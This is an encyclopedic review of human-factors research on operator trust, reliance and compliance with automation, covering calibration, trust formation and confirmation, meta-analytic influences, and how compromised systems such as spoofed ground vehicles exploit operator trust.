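# Operator trust in automated agents that may be compromised

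## Trust, reliance and compromise: the basic terms

Many automated systems have a human supervisor, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a plant operator watching a process controller, or an engineer watching a software agent carry out tasks on a company's computers. The supervisor often can't see the work directly, and must decide when to leave the system alone and when to step in based mostly on the system's own displays and messages. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, treats this decision largely as a matter of trust. The idea goes back at least to 1975, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with one another. However, an attacker who controls the system, or only its displays, can exploit the operator's trust.

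For example, an operator might supervise a remote ground vehicle as it drives a planned route out of sight. Every few seconds, the vehicle transmits its position, which appears as a dot on a map, along with its battery charge, motor temperature and sensor status. An on-board monitor raises an alert when it detects a fault. The operator has other work to do, but can let the vehicle drive on, stop it or take over the steering. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues studied people in a similar position, who flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched the ground while an imperfect aid monitored the aircraft's systems.

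### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives a widely used definition of trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. An agent may be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on the world on someone's behalf. The question of trust would not arise if the operator of a ground vehicle needed nothing from it, could see it and predict its every move, or would lose nothing if it drove into a ditch.

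The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Some writers go further and identify trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See resolve the disagreement with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what an operator does, and defining trust as behaviour would fail to separate it from these other influences.

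*Trustworthiness* is how far a system deserves trust. It is a property of the machine, whereas trust is a state of the person, and the two can be mismatched for a long time. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators can also trust a system too little. In some paper mills, they rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

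In their diagram, Lee and See use "trustworthiness" as another name for the automation's capability. That is adequate when nobody is interfering with the system, but when an attacker may be involved, trustworthiness has to include integrity as well as capability and reliability. Mayer and his co-authors used "integrity" to mean a person's adherence to principles that others find acceptable. The nearest equivalent in a machine is that it still acts and reports as its owners set it up to. A hijacked vehicle may drive as skilfully as it did before, but its operator should not trust it.

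### Reliance and compliance

*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the automation act, or of not intervening while it reports no problems. An operator can trust automation without relying on it, for example when they intend to use a vehicle's automatic obstacle avoidance but meet an obstacle with no time to switch it on. They can also rely on automation without much trust, for instance when a second vehicle is in trouble and they cannot watch both.

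*Compliance* is acting when the automation raises an alert or makes a recommendation. The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). An operator complies by stopping the vehicle when the monitor reports an overheating motor, and relies on the monitor by turning to other work when it raises no alert.

The two behaviours ought to rest on different evidence, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain. Compliance should depend on how often an alert is right (its *positive predictive value*), reliance on how often silence is right (the *negative predictive value*). These values can lie far apart in a single device. Suppose that the vehicle's monitor detects 90% of faults, raises a false alarm in 10% of the intervals without a fault, and that faults occur in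 10 intervals out of 1,000. It will then give 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so an alert is right about 8% of the time:

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 0.083

The monitor raises no alert in the other 892 intervals, and it misses a fault in only one of them. The operator has good reason to rely on the monitor when it raises no alert, and equally good reason to check an alert before acting on it, unless the fault would do so much harm that it is worth stopping without checking.

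People separate compliance and reliance, up to a point. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge for values outside a safe range. The gauge was hard to read by design. The main part of the experiment had 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group worked unaided. The others had an aid that spoke an alert, and the aid was either perfect, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

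With the aid that missed failures, they followed every true alert, and did so as quickly as the group with the perfect aid. Yet they agreed with its correct silences only 82% of the time, against 92% in the false-alarm group, and they caught nearly all of the missed failures themselves. Compliance stayed whole while reliance fell. (Each student in that group heard only eight true alerts, which is not many on which to rest a figure of 100%.)

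The separation did not hold for false alarms. They slowed the response to true alerts, but they also damaged the joystick task during periods when no alert had sounded, apparently because the students were watching the gauge when they had no need to. Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with cues that made both kinds of error. Changing how often a "no threat" cue was right had no detectable effect on compliance, whereas students whose "threat" cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on the "no threat" cues at all. In this second experiment, both kinds of cue were visible and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so it is hard to attribute the result to false alarms being easier to notice than misses. The students may have feared misses more. Whatever the cause, an operator whose vehicle keeps raising false alarms about its motor may also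 stop believing it when it reports that nothing is wrong.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is overtrust. Lee and See call trust that falls short distrust, but undertrust is a better name because distrust also means a settled expectation that a system will fail or do harm. They also describe two properties that can be poor even when trust is well matched on average. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with specific trust might believe the vehicle's battery reading but doubt its reported position, and doubt that only among tall buildings,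 where satellite signals are poor.

Calibration concerns trust as an attitude, and Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual terms for the corresponding errors of behaviour in 1997. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is, which produces devices like the monitor above, with eleven false alerts for every true one.

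Later writers have not always separated attitude from behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. One early study it describes, by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), defined calibration as a relation between the system's reliability and the user's *reliance*.

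The amount of reliance is a poor guide to its quality, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the vehicle reports before each of 100 stages of the route whether it is fit to continue, and 90 of the reports are right. The operator either acts on each report or does the opposite, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

| What the operator does | Reports followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
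| Follows every report | 100 | 90 |
| Follows 90 reports, chosen at random | 90 | 82 on average |
| Follows 90 reports and rejects 10, of which 6 are wrong | 90 | 92 |
| Follows exactly the 90 reports that are right | 90 | 100 |

The last three operators all rely on the vehicle at a rate that exactly matches its reliability, yet their results range from 82 to 100. Rejecting reports improves the result only if more than half of the rejected reports are wrong. An operator who knows only that the vehicle is 90% reliable should therefore follow every report. To do better, the operator needs information about which reports to doubt.

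Such information is easy to overrate. Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. In the aided blocks, a red or green cue suggested an answer two seconds before the grid appeared. Depending on the group and the colour, the cues were right between 75% and 95% of the time. The students could combine the cue with what they saw, but every group did worse than if they had ignored the grid and followed the cue. On a standard scale of discrimination, where zero is chance, the groups with the better cues scored 2.05 and 2.39 in their two aided blocks; following the cues alone would have scored 3.03. Selective reliance is the ideal, but a person who tries it without good grounds for doubt will often do worse than one who always follows a decent aid, at least when nobody has tampered with the aid.

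### Measuring trust

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe three kinds of measure: self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals.

Questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the system. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, used one to study an aid for power-grid operators, with a single pilot participant. After each trial, the participant used a five-point scale to rate things such as the aid's reliability, competence and understandability, and their faith in it. The software also logged their actions on the simulated grid. A questionnaire can show why someone trusts a system, but it records perceived reliability, which may differ from actual reliability. Li and colleagues point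 out that it also captures trust at one moment and misses the changes between measurements. Researchers can instead ask for a single rating at intervals during the task, which shows these changes but gives less detail and causes some interruption.

Behavioural measures include how often people follow a recommendation, how much they delegate, how quickly they decide and how closely they watch. These measures need a baseline, because stopping a vehicle after an alert does not show compliance if the operator would have stopped anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore measured how much each cue changed a person's readiness to report a threat, compared with blocks without cues. Physiological signals provide a continuous record. Some studies link lower skin conductance to higher trust, but it also varies with mental effort and emotional arousal, which often have other causes during a supervisor's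 shift.

People's ratings of automation often don't match how they use it. Lee and See cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but left the automated aids unused more often. One possible reason is that operators feel the final responsibility is theirs when they work with a machine, but shared when they work with a colleague. When Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, the users' confidence in its reliability became better calibrated, but their willingness to take its advice hardly changed.

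Two behavioural measures can also give conflicting results. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, measuring only agreement would have missed most of the damage from the false-alarm aid. Students agreed with 93% of its true alerts, which looks like healthy compliance, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first.

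### Compromise

A system is *compromised* when an adversary controls or alters its actions, its inputs or its reports about itself. The *Royal Majesty* was not compromised, because its navigation system broke down without an adversary's involvement. An attacker, unlike a random fault, can wait until the operator is busy and adjust the system's behavior to look normal. Lee and See remark that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. In a compromised system, the adversary's intentions have partly replaced the designers'.

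It matters just as much whether the trouble lies in what the system does or in what it reports.

| | Random fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **What the vehicle does** | A worn steering joint pulls it off the route, and the map shows the drift | An intruder sends steering commands, and the map shows the detour |
| **What the vehicle reports** | A failed sensor freezes the dot on the map | An intruder draws a plausible journey on the map while the vehicle goes elsewhere |

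In the top row, the operator can see that something is wrong but may not be able to tell from the map whether a worn joint or an intruder is responsible. In the bottom row, they may see nothing wrong, and the attack is worse than the fault because a frozen dot eventually looks odd, while a well-made false journey may never do so. A false report that all is well exploits the operator's reliance, and a false alarm exploits their compliance, for instance by persuading them to stop a healthy vehicle where the attacker wants it.

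An attack on the inputs can affect both rows at once. If someone broadcasts false satellite-positioning signals, the vehicle steers by the wrong position and sends that same position to the operator. Its software works as designed, and the operator sees the dot stay on the planned route while the vehicle leaves the road. This attack also corrupts the evidence the operator would use to detect it. An operator who begins to wonder about this may enter a state of suspicion, in which they perceive possible malice and look for explanations but have not yet settled on distrust.

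## Forming trust and confirming it

An operator on their first shift with a ground vehicle has to decide how closely to watch it without ever having seen it drive. They may have taken a training course, read the vehicle's safety certificate, heard what colleagues think of it and worked with other vehicles. A month later, they have also supervised it on sixty routes and seen it stop for two false alarms.

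*Trust formation* means arriving at an initial level of trust, mostly from evidence other than one's own experience with the system, such as reputation, training, briefings, certification, the system's appearance and analogy with other systems. *Trust confirmation* means testing that level against how the system behaves in use, which may support or contradict it. For example, an operator who watches an automated vehicle drive into a ditch on its second route has good reason to think their initial trust was too high.

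Whether evidence forms trust or confirms it depends on its source, not on when it arrives. A briefing in an operator's third year is still formation evidence. For the listener, so is a colleague's account of last week's routes, although the colleague learned it by watching. Demonstrations are a mixed case because the trainee sees the real vehicle move, but the trainer chose the route and may have chosen one that the vehicle always completes.

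### Evidence before use

People rarely work out how likely a new system is to fail. More often, as Lee and See describe, they put it in a familiar category and trust it as much as they trust that category. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. They treat machines similarly. In work by Nass and Moon, people thought a television set that showed only news provided better content than one that showed a variety of programmes.

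This kind of trust forms quickly but is fragile, because it depends on the situation being normal and the category being right. Lee and See cite an experiment in which trust fell substantially when researchers removed the binding contracts that defined people's roles.

Even a false reputation can offset direct experience. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

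Certification is more rigorous, but it too is evidence about a category. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) takes its definitions from NASA's systems engineering handbook. Qualification checks that a design will meet its requirements in the expected conditions, with some tests at the extremes. Certification is an audit of the resulting evidence. Engineers go through each process once, however many units they build, and the qualification holds only as long as the design stays the same. The operator of the fortieth vehicle is therefore relying on tests of the design. Those tests are good evidence that a vehicle of that design can climb a slope, but they don't show whether anyone has since tampered with this one.

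### Evidence from use

A user's trust in a new system can change quickly at first. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the user's early assessment as vague and unstable until it settles with use. The evidence that persuades someone to adopt a technology may differ from the evidence that keeps them using it. *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) cites research on online commerce in which perceived usefulness and ease of use did not predict whether people would keep using a technology after first accepting it.

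Operators can confirm their trust in some systems more easily than in others. They can compare an aid that highlights possible targets with the raw picture, without acting on what it highlights. However, Lee and See point out that operators can observe an automatic pump controller only while they are relying on it. The same is true of automated steering in a vehicle. Once operators take over, they learn nothing more about how the vehicle steers itself, and their trust may stay low for lack of evidence.

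Muir and Moray found that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may continue to grow even if faults occasionally occur. An operator who has supervised sixty routes may have watched only a small part of them, mostly through the vehicle's own reports.

### Other names for the distinction

The literature has no settled pair of names for formation and confirmation, and the existing pairs divide the evidence in slightly different places.

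Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, which Hobbs and colleagues draw on, separates three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, and learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Learned trust consists of *initial learned trust*, which a person has before interacting with the system, and *dynamic learned trust*, which changes during the interaction. Hobbs and colleagues note that a good reputation may raise initial trust, while expertise in the task the system has taken over may lower it. Initial and dynamic learned trust correspond most closely to formation and confirmation, but formation also includes dispositional trust.

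Merritt and Ilgen (2008) distinguish *dispositional* from *history-based* trust. They use "dispositional" to mean a person's trust in a particular machine when they first encounter it, which differs from its meaning in Hoff and Bashir's review. The term suits an experiment in which people know little about the machine beforehand, but it suits an operator less well if their initial trust comes from a certificate and a week's training.

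The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wants designers to establish a system's trustworthiness at design time and to give people ways to assess and deal with variations in it at run time. This distinction concerns when the system is assured, not what any particular operator knows. If a vehicle passed every design-time test but its operator never heard about it, the tests would not increase the operator's trust.

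MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) distinguishes between evidence that people can observe and evidence that others present to them, which is almost the distinction between confirming trust and forming it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the single word *assurance* for any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. The term covers both certification and a vehicle's estimate of its own chances of success. Because the definition depends on the effect on trust, a false report is also an assurance if the operator believes it.

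### The same questions before and after use

In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Merritt and Ilgen tested whether trust before use and trust after use are the same. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with the option of using an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust before they had used the aid and again afterward.

The answers related to other variables differently each time, which should not happen if trust is a single quantity that rises or falls. Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the six questions had measured two kinds of trust. A trust rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the person had already used the system when they gave it.

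The students' perceptions of the aid also accounted for 52% of the variation in their trust beyond the effect of its actual characteristics. Both perceptions and trust were measured by the students' own ratings, which may make the link look stronger than it is. Even so, the result suggests that confirmation depends on how an operator perceives a machine's behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, so two operators could watch the same vehicle drive the same routes and trust it to different degrees afterwards.

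Drzakowski, in a Michigan State University thesis, used a similar luggage task with 253 undergraduates and separated the decision to use the automatic screener from the decision to monitor it for errors. Both decisions were related to the students' trust in the screener and their feelings towards it. Monitoring matters for confirming trust because someone who uses a system without checking it gains experience with it but little evidence about whether to trust it.

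### Performance, process and purpose

In 1992, Lee and Moray identified three bases of trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See compare these with ability, integrity and benevolence, the three bases of trust in a person that Mayer and his co-authors proposed.

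Both formation and confirmation can supply evidence for each basis, though not equally well.

| Basis | Evidence before use | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Test results, or a colleague's account of the vehicle's record | Whether it reaches its destination and stops for obstacles |
| **Process** | Training in how it plans a route | Whether its choices of route fit what the training taught |
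| **Purpose** | The manual, and the owner's account of what the vehicle is for | Mostly inference from how it behaves over time |

*Initial Trustworthiness Perceptions of a Drone System* describes an experiment that gave participants evidence about two of these bases for a system they had never used. The researchers randomly assigned 163 people to watch one of four videos about a hypothetical drone system. One video was a control, and the others added information about the system's performance, its process or both. The participants then rated their beliefs about the system.

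The three bases also help explain a disagreement about the order in which trust develops. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust in a close relationship starts with *predictability*, the ability to anticipate what the other person will do. Next comes *dependability*, a judgement about their consistency, and finally *faith*, a general belief that one can rely on them. Muir proposed a similar sequence for automation in 1987. Predictability rests on performance, which an operator learns by watching. Dependability rests on process, which the operator can infer from consistent behaviour or learn through training. Faith rests on purpose, and in Muir's sequence it comes last, after much experience.

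When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, they found the opposite order. Faith was important early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, so they began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See resolve the conflict by treating the three bases as kinds of evidence that can arrive in any order, rather than as stages. A new operator usually has a manual before a track record, so faith can easily come first.

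People also infer one basis of trust from another. If a vehicle drives well for a month, its operator may conclude that its route planner is sound, and then that it serves the purpose they were told about. Trust that rests on several bases tends to be more stable than trust that rests on one. Lee and See also report, from research on close relationships, that trust is less fragile when it includes an understanding of the other party's motives. This stability is useful for ordinary faults, since one bad stop need not lead the operator to abandon a good vehicle. It may be a disadvantage in an attack, because an operator who is sure of the vehicle's purpose may explain away the few signs that something is wrong.

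### A trust score as a substitute for experience

Confirming trust takes time, and in some jobs it is dangerous. Anderson and Mun interviewed a small group of active-duty military personnel and veterans who had worked with technology that could seriously hurt them if it failed. The interviewees considered hands-on experience critical, but they gave just as much weight to a technology's reputation within the team. They also tended to reject new systems in favour of older ones they already trusted.

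Anderson and Mun propose to shorten this process with a trust score that would give new users some of what experienced users know. They distinguish *reason-based* trust, which people develop without direct contact, from *experience-based* trust, which they develop through repeated use. The score has a maximum of 300 points, with up to 100 each for hardware, algorithms and links. The format copies the US Marine Corps fitness test, which also adds up three scores out of 100, because military users would find it familiar.

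In the planned experiment, one group would see the scores and the other would not. Both groups would consider systems with three levels of human control: autonomous, remote-controlled and tethered. Participants would complete a survey before and after extensive field testing of the systems. The paper reports no results, so it provides no evidence that the score would work.

Regardless of the results, the score also hides differences between systems because it adds separate ratings into one total. A system with 90 points for hardware, 90 for algorithms and 30 for links scores 210, as does a system with 70 points for each. That difference matters to an operator who depends on a radio link with a vehicle out of sight. Anderson and Mun plan to look for better weights, but any single total will hide some differences of this kind. They acknowledge that an inaccurate score could have significant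 effects but leave the question outside their study.

A score may improve a reader's initial level of trust, but even an accurate score cannot confirm that trust, because the reader has still not seen the system work. A score from before deployment would also stay the same after an intruder took control of the system.

### When earlier confirmation still counts

An operator's experience with a system can lose its value because the system, the operator or the task has changed, or because the operator has learned something new about the risk of an attack.

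A vehicle may look the same after an overnight software update, and its operator may carry on as before. But if the update replaced the route planner, last month's routes are evidence only about the old planner. NASA's rule that qualification holds only while the design stays the same also applies here. The operator has to form trust in the new planner from the maker's test results and evidence that the update came from the maker, then confirm that trust in use.

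The rest of the operator's experience still counts for parts the update could not have affected, such as the battery and the motor. Operators seem able to separate their trust in this way. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Systems that learn are a harder case because they may change a little every day. The Defense Science Board warns that they will outgrow their initial verification. Workshop notes from the Computing Research Association (2020) call for continuous verification throughout an autonomous system's life, to account for new data and address faults found in operation. An operator should therefore give recent experience more weight than old experience, even if the system has had no formal update.

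At a shift handover, a new operator takes over the same vehicle. They have to form their own trust from the outgoing operator's report of what they confirmed by watching. How much that earlier confirmation helps depends on how well the outgoing operator passes it on. A report that the position drifted twice near tall buildings is more useful than "It's been fine all night." An incoming operator who has used the vehicle before also has their own confirmation up to the end of their last shift.

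The Defense Science Board suggests giving human teammates a history of an autonomous system's training, much as the armed forces use a person's service history and rank. Such a record could make handovers more reliable than memory does. But if the record and the outgoing operator's account both came only from the vehicle's displays, they would repeat any false reports an intruder had put there.

**A long record on easy missions before a hard one.** Suppose that the vehicle has completed 200 missions on dry roads in daylight and four across rough ground at night, all without a failure. If missions of each kind are independent and equally risky, the record on dry roads is strong evidence. A vehicle that failed on 1.5% of such missions would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 200:

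0.985^200 ≈ 0.049

The record on rough ground is much weaker. Even a vehicle that failed half the time would have about a 6% chance of completing all four missions:

0.5^4 ≈ 0.063

The 200 easy missions are still evidence about whatever both kinds of mission rely on, such as the motor and the radio. They provide little evidence about finding a path over rocks in the dark, so the operator has to form trust in that ability largely from scratch. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar standard in spaceflight, where a system counts as "flight proven" only after it has operated successfully in the actual environment.

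MITRE suggests building up the missing evidence gradually, as airlines do with twin-engine aircraft. They are allowed to fly further from suitable diversion airports as confidence in the engines' reliability grows. The operator could likewise send the vehicle over short stretches of rough ground before a long crossing. If even that is too uncertain, the operator could use run-time assurance, described in the Computing Research Association notes, to keep the vehicle's behaviour within safe bounds when nobody can verify in advance that it is safe enough. This might be a separate controller that limits the vehicle's speed and stops it at steep slopes.

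**News of an intrusion at a sister site.** Nothing about the operator's own vehicle has visibly changed. The news is the kind of evidence operators use to form trust, but it arrives after they have formed it. Its importance depends on what the two sites share. A stolen password that worked only at the other site gives the operator little reason to worry about this one, but a flaw in software that both sites use is much more serious.

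The operator's experience is still evidence that the vehicle can drive well, but it is poor evidence that the owner still controls it, because a hijacked vehicle can drive just as well. The habit of judging each controller separately makes sense when faults are independent, but it could mislead the operator here because the same flaw may expose every vehicle. Operators do seem to consider why a failure happened. Lee and See cite work by Bisantz and Seong in which failures caused by sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures.

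The operator therefore has to form trust in the vehicle's integrity again, using evidence that an intruder on the vehicle could not have altered. The old record is still evidence of how the vehicle behaved under its owner's control, but only up to the date when an intruder could first have got in. Good driving after that date does not show who was in control.

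## What makes operators trust automation more or less

Two operators can supervise the same vehicle on the same routes and trust it to different degrees. One may be wary of machines in general, have three other vehicles to watch, or remember a night when the vehicle stopped for a shadow. Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted such influences into the dispositional, situational and learned layers described earlier.

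They connect *dispositional trust* with culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on factors outside the operator, such as workload, risk and task difficulty, and on internal ones, such as mood, expertise and self-confidence. Design features such as appearance and transparency affect *learned trust* by changing how the operator perceives the system's performance.

All three layers act at once. A tired operator who dislikes machines may still leave the vehicle alone because it has a good record.

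Lee and See describe three processes through which these influences affect trust. In the *analytic* process, the operator reasons from evidence, for instance by counting failures. In the *analogical* process, the operator judges the vehicle by its category or reputation. The *affective* process works through feelings, such as unease after the vehicle lurches. An operator can therefore come to trust a vehicle more without learning anything about how well it works.

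### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. For experiments, the usual measure is the difference between two groups' average trust, divided by the spread of individual ratings (*d*, or the similar *g*). If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.71 means the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the machine more than about 76% of the other group. For studies that only observe how two things vary together, the measure is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1.

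*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) covers 29 studies of trust in robots, of which eleven provided experimental effects and ten provided correlations. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extends the work to automation of all kinds, with group comparisons from 30 studies and correlations from 16. The table gives the average effects, with the number of studies in brackets where the analysts reported it.

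| Source of influence | Robots, experiments (*d*) | Robots, correlations (*r*) | All automation, group comparisons (*g*) | All automation, correlations (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All factors** | 0.71 (11) | 0.26 (10) | 0.48 (30) | 0.34 (16) |
| **The machine** | 0.67 (8) | 0.24 (8) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| **Its performance** | 0.71 (2) | 0.34 (5) | | |
| **Its attributes, such as appearance** | 0.47 (8) | 0.03 (5) | | |
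| **The person** | −0.02 (2) | 0.09 (7) | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| **The environment** | 0.47 (5) | 0.11 (4) | Too few studies | Too few studies |

In every column, the machine affects trust more than the person does. In the correlations for all automation, factors in the machine account for about 17% of the variation in trust, while factors in the person account for less than 3%.

The two analyses disagree about how much the person affects trust in experiments, but the figure for robots, −0.02, is weak evidence. It averages only two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. To get that average, the first study must carry about 97% of the weight, which would leave roughly seven of the 202 participants in the second, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The estimate for a robot's performance also rests on two experiments, but their results were close (0.71 and 0.74).

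Later analyses support the broad division into person, machine and context. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, updated the robot analysis and found significant influences in each category. Kaplan and colleagues (online 2021, print 2023) did the same for artificial intelligence with 65 articles, and found that reliability and human-like features were among the factors that predicted trust. Presenting that work to a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*, called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare". A larger analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, pools 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, but it measures acceptance of AI, and people can accept a tool they don't much trust.

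The agreement among the four analyses of trust is weaker support than it looks, because Hancock worked on all of them and the later ones build on the earlier ones.

Correlations also don't establish the direction of cause. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants with an automated aid had to manoeuvre at a safe distance from a hazard. Those who trusted the aid more also complied with it more (*r* = 0.67 in the control group). Trust may have led them to comply, but people who complied more also manoeuvred more safely, so they may have trusted the aid because following it had worked. A third factor, such as a general liking for machines, could also have raised both trust and compliance.

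Hancock and colleagues found that researchers, even in the experiments, measured trust almost entirely by self-report, once, after an interaction. They also counted any increase in trust as a positive effect, whether or not the robot deserved it. A robot that concealed its failures could therefore produce a large positive effect, and the figures in the table don't show whether people's trust became better calibrated.

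### Disposition

Disposition matters most when an operator has little other information, so it influences trust more before use than after. The measured effects are small. For robots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between human factors and trust runs from 0.00 to 0.19.

The samples may hide some of the effect. If an experiment's participants are all students of about the same age from the same country, their dispositions may differ too little to produce a strong correlation. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, relays a related warning from Pak and colleagues that many early studies used highly trained people, often from the armed forces, whose organisational culture may have shaped how they thought about trust and teamwork.

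Experiments can't easily settle whether age or personality affects an operator's trust in automation, because researchers can't assign either at random. A comparison of older and younger operators shows only a correlation, even if researchers report it as a difference between groups.

### Workload

Workload often changes reliance more than it changes trust. Suppose a vehicle sends 20 reports an hour, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one against the camera. Checking every report takes ten minutes of each hour for one vehicle and the whole hour for six. An operator who has six vehicles and any other duties must therefore accept some reports unchecked. Hoff and Bashir cite studies in which heavy workload weakened the link between trust and reliance, because people used automation to keep up whether or not they trusted it.

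Automation doesn't always make work feel easier, even when it makes it faster. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to use, first by themselves in training and later with an automated aid. With the aid and a basic display, their average time per choice fell from about 14 seconds to 11.7, but their average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 4.5. The comparison is rough because participants had already practiced the task before they used the aid. One plausible reason for the higher rating is that evaluating the aid's advice took additional effort.

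### Risk

Greater risk means an operator can lose more by trusting a system, even if the system performs just as well. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested the effect of risk with real money. Thirty participants each received $50 and defended a simulated no-fly zone for seven minutes. Each controlled four uncrewed aircraft on one side, while an automated partner controlled four on the other. Participants who scored below a set standard lost $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group.

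They could destroy targets in the partner's area, but the scoring discouraged them from doing so needlessly. A major target there earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it and 30 if the participant did, and cost 30 points if it got through. If *p* is the partner's chance of success and the participant never misses, the two choices have equal value when:

50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 30, so *p* = 0.75

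The values for minor targets (25, 15 and −15) give the same result. A participant should therefore leave a target to any partner with more than a 75% chance of destroying it. The threshold is lower if the participant sometimes misses or has to neglect their own area.

The high-risk group intervened in the partner's area more often and let fewer targets into the no-fly zone overall, but it did not score significantly higher. Shaw concluded that high stakes may lead operators to underuse automation and add to their own workload.

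Shaw used these interventions as a measure of trust, but people who stand to lose $40 may try harder everywhere, including in their partner's area, while trusting the partner as much as before. Greater effort would also explain why fewer targets got through.

### Self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to take over from automation has to compare it with the alternative, usually their own manual control. In a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control automatically or by hand, and rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control. They generally chose automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when the reverse was true, although individuals were also biased towards one or the other.

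Suppose an operator rates their trust in a vehicle's steering at 60 out of 100 and their confidence in their own remote steering at 75. They will tend to steer it themselves. If fog then blurs the camera picture and their self-confidence falls to 40, they will tend to let the vehicle steer, though they trust it no more than before. Someone who looked only at how much they relied on the vehicle would think their trust had increased.

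Operators' confidence in their own skill, like their trust in automation, can be too high or too low. An operator who overrates their own driving will take over from a vehicle that drives better, and one who underrates it may leave a failing vehicle in control. Training in manual control can therefore help operators judge when to rely on the automation, even if it teaches them nothing about how the automation works.

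### Reliability

Reliability is the most direct influence in the learned layer. People tend to trust a system more when it fails less, and a few conspicuous failures can greatly reduce their trust. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot that the US military deployed in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements.

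To learn how reliable each machine is, operators have to attribute each failure to the right one. Shaw tested whether 161 students did this while supervising four simulated aircraft. When an aircraft found a target, an automated system labelled the target as friendly or enemy. The students could view a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before answering, or accept the label without looking. The labels for three of the aircraft were always right. The labels for the fourth were always right in half of the conditions and right 70% of the time in the rest. Some students learned the accuracy rates in advance and received feedback after each answer, while the others received neither.

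Uninformed participants with a faulty aircraft rated all four aircraft about equally and checked them about equally often. Informed participants matched their trust to each aircraft better, but their performance improved only slightly.

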